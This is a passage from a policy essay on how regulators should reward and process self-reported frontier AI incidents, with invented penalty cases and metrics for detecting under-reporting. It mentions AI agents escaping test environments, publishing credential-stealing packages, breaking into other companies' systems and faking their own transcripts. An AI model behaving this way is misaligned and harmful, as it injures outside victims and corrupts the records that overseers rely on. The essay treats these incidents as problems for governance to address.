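Under a voluntary system, the regulator can't penalise companies for not reporting. There is also some evidence that reporting to an enforcer makes companies more careful. Kesari (2023), whom Wei and Heim cite, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average. Germany's rule suggests a compromise for AI, in which developers would have to report near misses but the regulator couldn't use the reports to fine them.

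### Safe harbours for AI

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, describes two ways the EU could reward reporting. A full safe harbour, like those in aviation, would protect a provider from sanctions if it reported an incident. In a softer version, the AI Office would publish guidance saying that it trusts transparent providers more. It would treat providers that reported all their incidents as acting in good faith, and would focus on monitoring rather than penalising them.

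LawAI wants such incentives because providers may interpret their reporting duties narrowly. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office.

The softer version would need no new legislation, and the Office could still fine a provider for a serious breach. But a provider can't put a value on "increased trust", and the Office can't easily check that a provider has reported everything. If Alder reported eight of its ten incidents, it would look as candid as a provider that had only eight and reported them all.

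Celone and colleagues recommend a law shielding organisations from liability or enforcement related to reporting safety incidents, according to Legal Theory Blog's summary, *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026). They argue that companies investigate less formally when a thorough analysis of an incident could help a claimant prove fault. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, though the survey measured intentions rather than actual reporting.

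Until such a law exists, Celone and colleagues advise companies to separate automatic factual records from investigations directed by lawyers. Engineers could then learn from the records without seeing the lawyers' views on blame. A company might abuse this by sending every embarrassing question to its lawyers to keep the answers privileged. To guard against this, the proposal sets in advance the technical threshold at which the lawyers take over.

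A broad shield faces strong political opposition, including from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration in October as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented the recent testing failures. If so, a full safe harbour would excuse developers for neglecting well-known precautions. This is a good argument against automatically forgiving the conduct, but not against protecting the report. Independent Australia would give credit to organisations that promptly contain, report and correct a problem, and impose heavier penalties on those that suppress evidence.

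### Who is bound by the promise?

A promise normally protects a company only from the authority that makes it. A legislature can make the promise bind other authorities and courts, but only within its own jurisdiction.

| Who makes the promise | Who may have to honour it | Who remains free to act |
|---|---|---|
| A single agency, through its enforcement policy | That agency | Other agencies, foreign regulators and private claimants |
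| The US Congress, through a law like CIRCIA | Federal and state authorities, and American courts | Foreign regulators and courts |
| EU legislators | EU and national authorities, and courts in the EU | American authorities and courts |

The White House's AI task force gave its advice on leniency at a November meeting with federal agencies. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a story on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, presents the advice as an incentive for AI developers as well as victims of AI-driven attacks. That reading would make the advice a sharper reversal of October's warnings. The task force reportedly feared that older standards for acting on cyber incidents were discouraging companies from sharing information.

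The FTC chair attended the meeting, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. But the advice does not bind the agencies. Even if all of them followed it, California's Attorney General, the European Commission and injured customers could still take action.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would simplify matters by overriding the incident reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the forum post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*. But it would leave general law in place, so someone harmed by an AI agent could probably still sue for negligence.

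A protected report can also reach an authority that never agreed to protect it. LawAI notes that the AI Act allows European regulators to share incident information with their American counterparts. It also urges American prosecutors to test whether the federal anti-hacking law applies when a developer's agents break into other computers. A developer that reported an incident to the Commission in return for leniency could therefore be prosecuted in the United States over the same incident. To keep its promise meaningful, a regulator would have to share protected reports only with authorities that agreed to the same limits on their use.

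### What victims and the public are owed

If an AI agent has entered a company's systems, the company may need to change its passwords the same day, so a confidential report to a regulator can't replace a warning to the company. The two can coexist, as they do in data protection law. When a breach puts people at high risk, the organisation must notify them as well as the authority. Germany protects both notices from use in proceedings for a fine, but the people affected can still claim compensation.

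Compensation is the hardest part of the bargain. If the medical supplier can use Alder's report in court, Alder has a reason to write a vaguer one. If the law blocks the supplier's claim, the supplier bears a $4 million loss that Alder caused. CIRCIA's approach would keep the report out of court but let the supplier obtain Alder's logs and question its staff. Alder would still expect to pay, so this protection might not persuade a developer to report if its main fear is lawsuits. Abolishing the claims would bring in more reports but leave victims to bear their own losses.

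The public has a weaker claim to see a report immediately, because some details could help attackers. But it needs enough information to judge whether companies and regulators are learning from failures. LawAI recommends that California send confidential alerts to developers with the same vulnerability and publish anonymised findings. Hoefer adds that incident records can help insurers judge which precautions reduce risk, and help courts distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones. Since readers could often guess which developer an anonymised finding described, a fixed delay before publication may protect companies better than removing their names. The fixed delay would also prevent a regulator from keeping a report secret indefinitely to hide its failure to act.

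## How should an AI regulator respond to a self-report, step by step?

A regulator that receives a self-report has to deal with a possible danger before it knows whether anyone was at fault, so the procedure below starts with safety and leaves penalties until later. No AI regulator follows all of it, but regulators in other industries already take most of the steps in some form.

| Step | Existing practice | Inference for frontier AI |
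|---|---|---|
| 1. Contain the danger | The NRC can shut down a reactor, and the European Commission can order urgent interim measures | Keep the order narrow, give it an end date, and require no finding of fault |
| 2. Check that the report is complete | Nuclear plants send a quick notice first and a full report later | Allow a week to correct honest mistakes |
| 3. Find the cause | Nuclear plants must explain the cause in their full report | Use records that the AI agents could not alter |
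| 4. Judge the company's conduct | The NRC considers who found the problem, the plant's record and its repairs, and the EPA also considers promptness | Count repeated causes, not the number of reports |
| 5. Choose the response | The EPA waives the punitive fine for companies that meet its conditions | Set separate penalties for the failure and for the reporting |
| 6. Verify the repair | The FAA requires a lasting fix that satisfies it | Repeat the failed test, including on the next model |
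| 7. Share the lesson | NASA removes names from aviation reports, and INPO shares lessons among nuclear plants | Warn developers with the same weakness within days |

### Containing the danger and getting the facts

The safety order should be the narrowest one that removes the danger. If an agent escaped through a flaw in one test environment, the regulator can suspend tests there and leave the company's public products alone. Broad orders would make other developers afraid to report. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Commission spokesperson, asked about OpenAI's incidents, said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. A regulator needs that power, but if officials mention it mainly after companies disclose incidents, companies may come to see a recall as a consequence of disclosure.

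*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. The Commission must find both an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement, meaning that the provider appears to have broken the AI Act. If a careful provider's model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission may therefore have to evaluate the model before it can restrict it. A new law should let the regulator order such measures based on the risk alone.

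The company's first notice can be short, because speed matters more than detail on the first day. Within a week, the developer should answer a fixed list of questions:

- When did the incident happen, and is any harm continuing?
- Who noticed it, and when?
- Which models took part?
- Who outside the company is affected?
- Has anything similar happened before?
- Which records still exist?

If an answer is missing or wrong, the regulator should ask again and allow another week before treating the failure as an offence. It should not give this second chance to a company whose staff knew the right answer when they sent the report.

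Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, a provider can be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But this penalty is in the same clause as the one for ignoring formal requests, so a provider might argue that it does not apply to a voluntary report. The AI Office can avoid this dispute by repeating its most important questions in a formal request.

Investigators can't always trust a developer's records, even when the developer is honest. According to LawAI, about 1,200 agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident, about 700 took part in the attack, and some faked their transcripts. Investigators therefore need network records and other logs that the agents could not edit. Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission can demand as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have, including to its weights and the computers that run it. The Commission can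 also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what the investigators are examining. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with the provider in at least the previous 12 months.

The regulator should also ask the developer to look for earlier incidents with the same cause. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that some financial rules require firms to group their incidents to find common causes, but it found no equivalent in any of the AI rules it examined.

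### Judging conduct and choosing the response

The regulator should measure promptness from the day an employee had good reason to suspect an incident. It can judge candour by comparing the report with messages and logs from the same days. It should also check whether the same cause appears earlier in the company's record. A developer that has reported eight unrelated near misses may simply be looking harder than a rival that has reported none. A good repair starts quickly and covers other places where the same flaw could exist.

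The regulator can then decide on two penalties, one for the failure and one for the way the company reported it.

| What the regulator finds | Penalty for the failure | Penalty for the reporting |
|---|---|---|
| No breach of the rules, with a prompt and full report | None | None |
| A first careless breach without serious harm, promptly reported and repaired | Only the money the company saved through the breach | None |
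| A deliberate or repeated breach, or one that did serious harm, promptly reported | A fine, reduced for the report but not to zero | None |
| A late report of any incident | Little or no reduction for any breach | A fine that rises with the delay |
| A hidden or falsely reported incident | No reduction for any breach | The heaviest fine |

The regulator would penalize a developer for hiding an incident, even one the developer was not to blame for. It would also penalize a developer that reports a serious breach, but always less than if the developer had hidden it.

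### Verifying the repair and sharing the lesson

An expert who does not work for the developer should repeat the test that failed. The regulator needs to be able to reopen the case if the repair later proves inadequate. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the required measures don't work, the provider breaks binding commitments, the decision to close rested on incomplete or misleading information, or the risks from the model change significantly.

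The regulator should warn other developers as soon as it understands the flaw, without waiting to settle the penalty. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends describing incidents with standard categories instead of narrative text, and making each category broad enough to contain several reports so that readers cannot easily identify the company. It cites EU aviation rules, which combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, remove names, and do not punish honest mistakes. There are so few frontier developers that many categories would contain only one report, so an alert may have to describe the flaw and the repair but leave out the incident.

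### Three invented cases

In the cases below, the law requires developers to report every such incident within 72 hours, and the regulator has all the powers the procedure needs. Each developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. The first set of fines uses California's limit of $1 million per violation, with the amount scaled by severity, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes. The second uses the AI Act's limit of 3 per cent of turnover, or €600 million, for the whole case. No law sets the amounts within those limits, and other amounts would be defensible.

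| | Birch | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A contained escape, reported within three days | A partial report, made after the victim went public | A repeated failure with a known cause and two deaths |
| Safety order | Keep the affected test paused | Warn the victim's customers the same day | Stop all tests in which agents could reach outside networks |
| Fine with a limit of $1 million per violation | None | $2.5 million | $2 million |
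| Fine with a limit of 3% of turnover | None | €120 million | €450 million |
| Other measures | Written notice and a repeat test | A year of outside audits | An outside expert must approve the restart |

On Monday 1 March 2027, a Birch agent leaves its test environment and reaches an internal file server. A monitor alerts staff, who stop the agent before it reaches the internet. An engineer had forgotten to check the agent's permissions that morning, as the safety plan required. Birch reports everything on Thursday.

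The regulator keeps the test paused until an expert has repeated it successfully, and sends a written notice of the breach. It does not fine Birch under either limit, because this was a first careless breach and the missed check saved almost nothing.

Suppose Birch thought there was a 10 per cent chance of exposure if it kept quiet. Under the $1 million limit, exposure would cost it $2 million in fines, for the missed check and the missing report, and another $1 million in lost business, so keeping quiet would cost $300,000 on average. If reporting takes $100,000 of staff time, Birch does better to report as long as the fine it would then face is below $200,000. If it puts the chance of exposure at 5 per cent, the fine would have to be below $50,000. The regulator doesn't know which estimate Birch is using, so it is safer to charge no fine if Birch reports itself.

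Under the 3 per cent limit, the regulator could fine a company €60 million for hiding such an incident. If we treat euros and dollars as equal, staying silent would then cost Birch about €6.1 million on average. A small fine for the reported breach would be unlikely to change Birch's decision, but the regulator would gain little from it.

In the second case, Cedar's staff discover on 20 April that one of its agents has broken into a payroll company. They fix the test environment and tell nobody. On 10 May the payroll company announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. Cedar reports two days later, but leaves out the April discovery and the fact that the agent copied customers' passwords.

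The regulator finds the passwords in Cedar's logs and orders Cedar to warn the customers that day. Under the $1 million limit, Cedar pays $1 million for reporting late, $1 million for making a misleading report and $500,000 for poor containment. The last fine is below the limit because the poor containment was careless, not deliberate. Cedar gets no reduction for its report. Under the 3 per cent limit, the three fines are €40 million, €60 million and €20 million. A full report on 12 May would have spared Cedar the second fine under either limit, so even a company that has missed the deadline has a reason to be truthful.

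The fines also affect whether a company in Cedar's position would report in April. The earlier reporting condition used collateral costs of $5 million after a report and $8 million after exposure. With a 40 per cent chance of exposure, silence costs an average of 0.4 × (2.5 + 8), or $4.2 million. Reporting costs $5 million, so the fines are too small to make it worthwhile. If audits cost an exposed company another $2 million, the two options would cost the same. Under the 3 per cent limit, silence would cost about €51 million on average, and the company would do far better to report in April.

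The third case begins in January, when an Elm agent escapes using a password that staff had left in testing software. Elm reports the escape, promises to remove all such passwords, and later assures the regulator it has. In fact, an employee marked the job as finished without checking, and the regulator didn't verify Elm's claim. In September another agent finds a remaining password, escapes, and disables an ambulance dispatch service for six hours, and two patients die. Elm shuts down the agent and sends a full report within five hours.

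Elm pays the $1 million maximum twice, once for failing to make the repair and once for the false assurance. It would have owed another $1 million if it had hidden the September incident. Cedar pays more than Elm, although nobody died in Cedar's case, because the law caps the fine for each violation regardless of harm. The order to stop its tests will probably cost Elm much more than the fines.

The 3 per cent limit allows a fine of up to €600 million, and Elm pays €450 million. The Commission can fine a provider for negligence, so it would not need to prove that Elm's managers knew the assurance was false. The regulator reserves the remaining €150 million for a company that also conceals the incident. If it fined Elm the full €600 million, the next company in Elm's position could lie without risking a larger fine.

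Elm had little chance of hiding the September incident, so it needed only a modest reason to report it. The penalty has a greater effect on companies deciding whether to report a harmless first incident, like Elm's in January. They might conclude that an early report makes the cause "already known" and exposes them to a larger fine if it leads to another incident. To prevent this, the regulator should treat a cause as known from the day the company's staff understood it, whether or not they reported it. Elm is then fined for leaving the flaw in place, and the fine would have been at least as large if it had kept the January escape secret.

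### Difficulties particular to frontier AI

Officials will come to know the staff of the few frontier developers well, and each developer can afford to lobby over its own case. Regulators also have few experts. At the European Commission's AI Office, 40 of 140 staff work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A published penalty schedule makes lobbying harder, because an official who departs from it has to explain why. Officials who deal with a company every week should not also set its penalties.

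Outsiders can provide another check. If a case began when a business that builds products on a model complained, the Commission must let that business give its views before closing the case. Victims such as the payroll company and the ambulance service should have the same right.

Fines can also be tiny compared with a developer's income. A company with a turnover of €20 billion a year takes in €1 million about every 26 minutes, while a 3 per cent fine equals about 11 days of turnover. Where the legal limit on fines is low, the regulator has to rely on measures that take up the company's time, such as requiring outside audits and approval before it restarts a test. California's Office of Emergency Services can't require either. LawAI recommends authorising it to compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved with outside experts, and publish its findings.

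A fine cannot undo a death or recover stolen weights, so the regulator's best chance to prevent irreversible harm is to learn from near misses and insist on repairs while the damage is still small. The Birch case therefore deserves as much technical attention as the Elm case, even though it leads to no fine. For the most dangerous abilities, the regulator should require proof of containment before a test begins, just as drug and vehicle regulators require proof of safety before a product goes on sale.

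New models may arrive before an investigation ends. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, during the Hugging Face incident, and published its technical report on the incident 48 days later. A repair order that covered only the models in the incident could soon be irrelevant. LawAI proposes attaching the reporting duty to the developer instead of the model and making developers preserve evidence for five years. Repair duties could also attach to the developer, who would have to show that the repair still works before giving a new model similar access.

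The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, even if the provider has since retired the model involved. Each formal request for information restarts that period, but the total normally can't exceed ten years, not counting time in court.

Standards for containing AI agents are still unsettled. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged in its guidelines that outside evaluators might at first use inconsistent methods. A regulator can still penalise a developer for breaking its own promises or leaving a known flaw in place. When a failure is new, the regulator should issue an alert and give other developers a few weeks to fix it. After that, the same failure would count as a known flaw. If Thallam is right that years-old security standards could have prevented the recent escapes, some flaws count as known without any alert.

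When developers are racing each other, a delay puts a company behind its rivals. If Birch reports a flaw and has to pause its tests for a month, a rival that uses the same software and says nothing gains a month. The regulator should therefore check every developer that uses the software and pause the affected tests wherever it finds the flaw. Birch and its rival would then both lose time. This works only if the regulator can inspect companies that have reported nothing.

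### Fixed triggers or discretion?

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act explicitly requires authorities to respond to serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, but leaves intervention over a general-purpose model with systemic risk to the Commission's discretion. The AI Office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those prove insufficient, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Officials therefore have to decide when a discussion has failed, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors waited too long to make a similar decision.

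Fixed triggers would make it harder to put off the decision. For example:

- If the developer has not answered the standard questions after two weeks, the regulator sends a formal request.
- If a promised repair is 30 days late, the regulator makes it a binding order.
- If the same cause leads to a second incident, the regulator appoints an outside investigator.

These triggers should determine when the regulator acts but not the size of the fine, which depends on facts that a simple rule would miss, such as whether an engineer forgot a check or a manager cancelled it. Schuett and colleagues note that specific rules are easier to enforce but can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Officials should therefore be able to override a trigger if they record their reasons and a senior colleague agrees.

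Regulators face a similar choice about leniency. In its guidelines, the Commission promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate" approach. Without a fixed discount for self-reports, officials can judge each case individually, but companies may come to believe that good lobbyists will get them better terms.

A published policy makes the reward for reporting predictable, but a company could then break a rule while planning to confess later. To discourage this, the regulator should still take back the money the company saved through the breach, and exclude deliberate and repeated breaches from the full waiver. It should publish the minimum penalty reduction for a prompt and complete report, so that companies can rely on it, and keep the discretion to give more for unusual honesty or help. Whenever officials go beyond the minimum, they should publish their reasons, without details that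 could help an attacker.

### Measuring whether the policy deters reporting

A fall in self-reports may not mean fewer incidents, as Alder's second year showed, so the regulator should also track the share of known incidents that someone else revealed first. It should count cases like OpenAI's RubyGems incident, even if it is unclear whether the law required a formal report. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the AI Office knew about that incident without one.

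Suppose outsiders discover 20 incidents in a year. Developers had already reported 12 of them before knowing that anyone else had noticed. Developers also reported 18 incidents that no outsider found. Outsiders therefore revealed 8 of the 38 known incidents first, or 21 per cent.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many incidents nobody revealed. Developers had reported 12 of the 20 incidents that outsiders found, or 60 per cent. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 30 reports imply a total of 50. Developers and outsiders together revealed 38, which would leave 12 unknown. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. Here it probably underestimates the total, because developers are more likely to report incidents that they expect outsiders to find. The estimate would also change a lot if the counts differed by a few incidents.

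Random audits would provide better evidence. Each year, auditors could choose several hundred test runs at random from each developer, search the records for reportable incidents, and check whether the company reported them. This would reveal incidents that left no trace outside the company. The auditors should also interview staff, because automated monitors can miss incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

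Several other measures can help the regulator interpret the results.

| Measure | Sign that companies may be holding back | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents first revealed by others | It rises | Outsiders have become better at finding incidents |
| Time from discovery to report | It grows, especially after a large fine | Incidents have become more complicated |
| Important facts added only after the regulator asks | They become more common | The reporting form is unclear |
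| Seriousness of reported incidents | Reports are increasingly about trivial events | Developers have prevented more of the serious ones |
| Unreported incidents found in random audits | They rise as a share of all incidents the audits find | Staff do not understand what they must report |

The regulator also has to count incidents consistently. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether repeats of the same failure should count as one incident or many. If 700 agents exploit the same flaw during one test, a developer could report one incident or 700. The regulator could count each test or deployment once and record the number of agents separately. It should keep the same rule for several years, because a new definition could change the number of reported incidents more than any fine does.

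Publishing the totals would let outsiders check the regulator too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether officials publish records of how they handled particular incidents and whether they responded to incidents in public databases. If a database contains a serious incident for which the regulator has no report, the regulator should find out why.

The regulator should compare the audit results before and after each major penalty or policy change. If developers hide more incidents after it fines a company for a failure that the company reported, it should consider larger penalty reductions for self-reports. If they hide more after it has waived several fines, more leniency may not help. They may not expect to be caught, in which case the regulator should spend more on detection.
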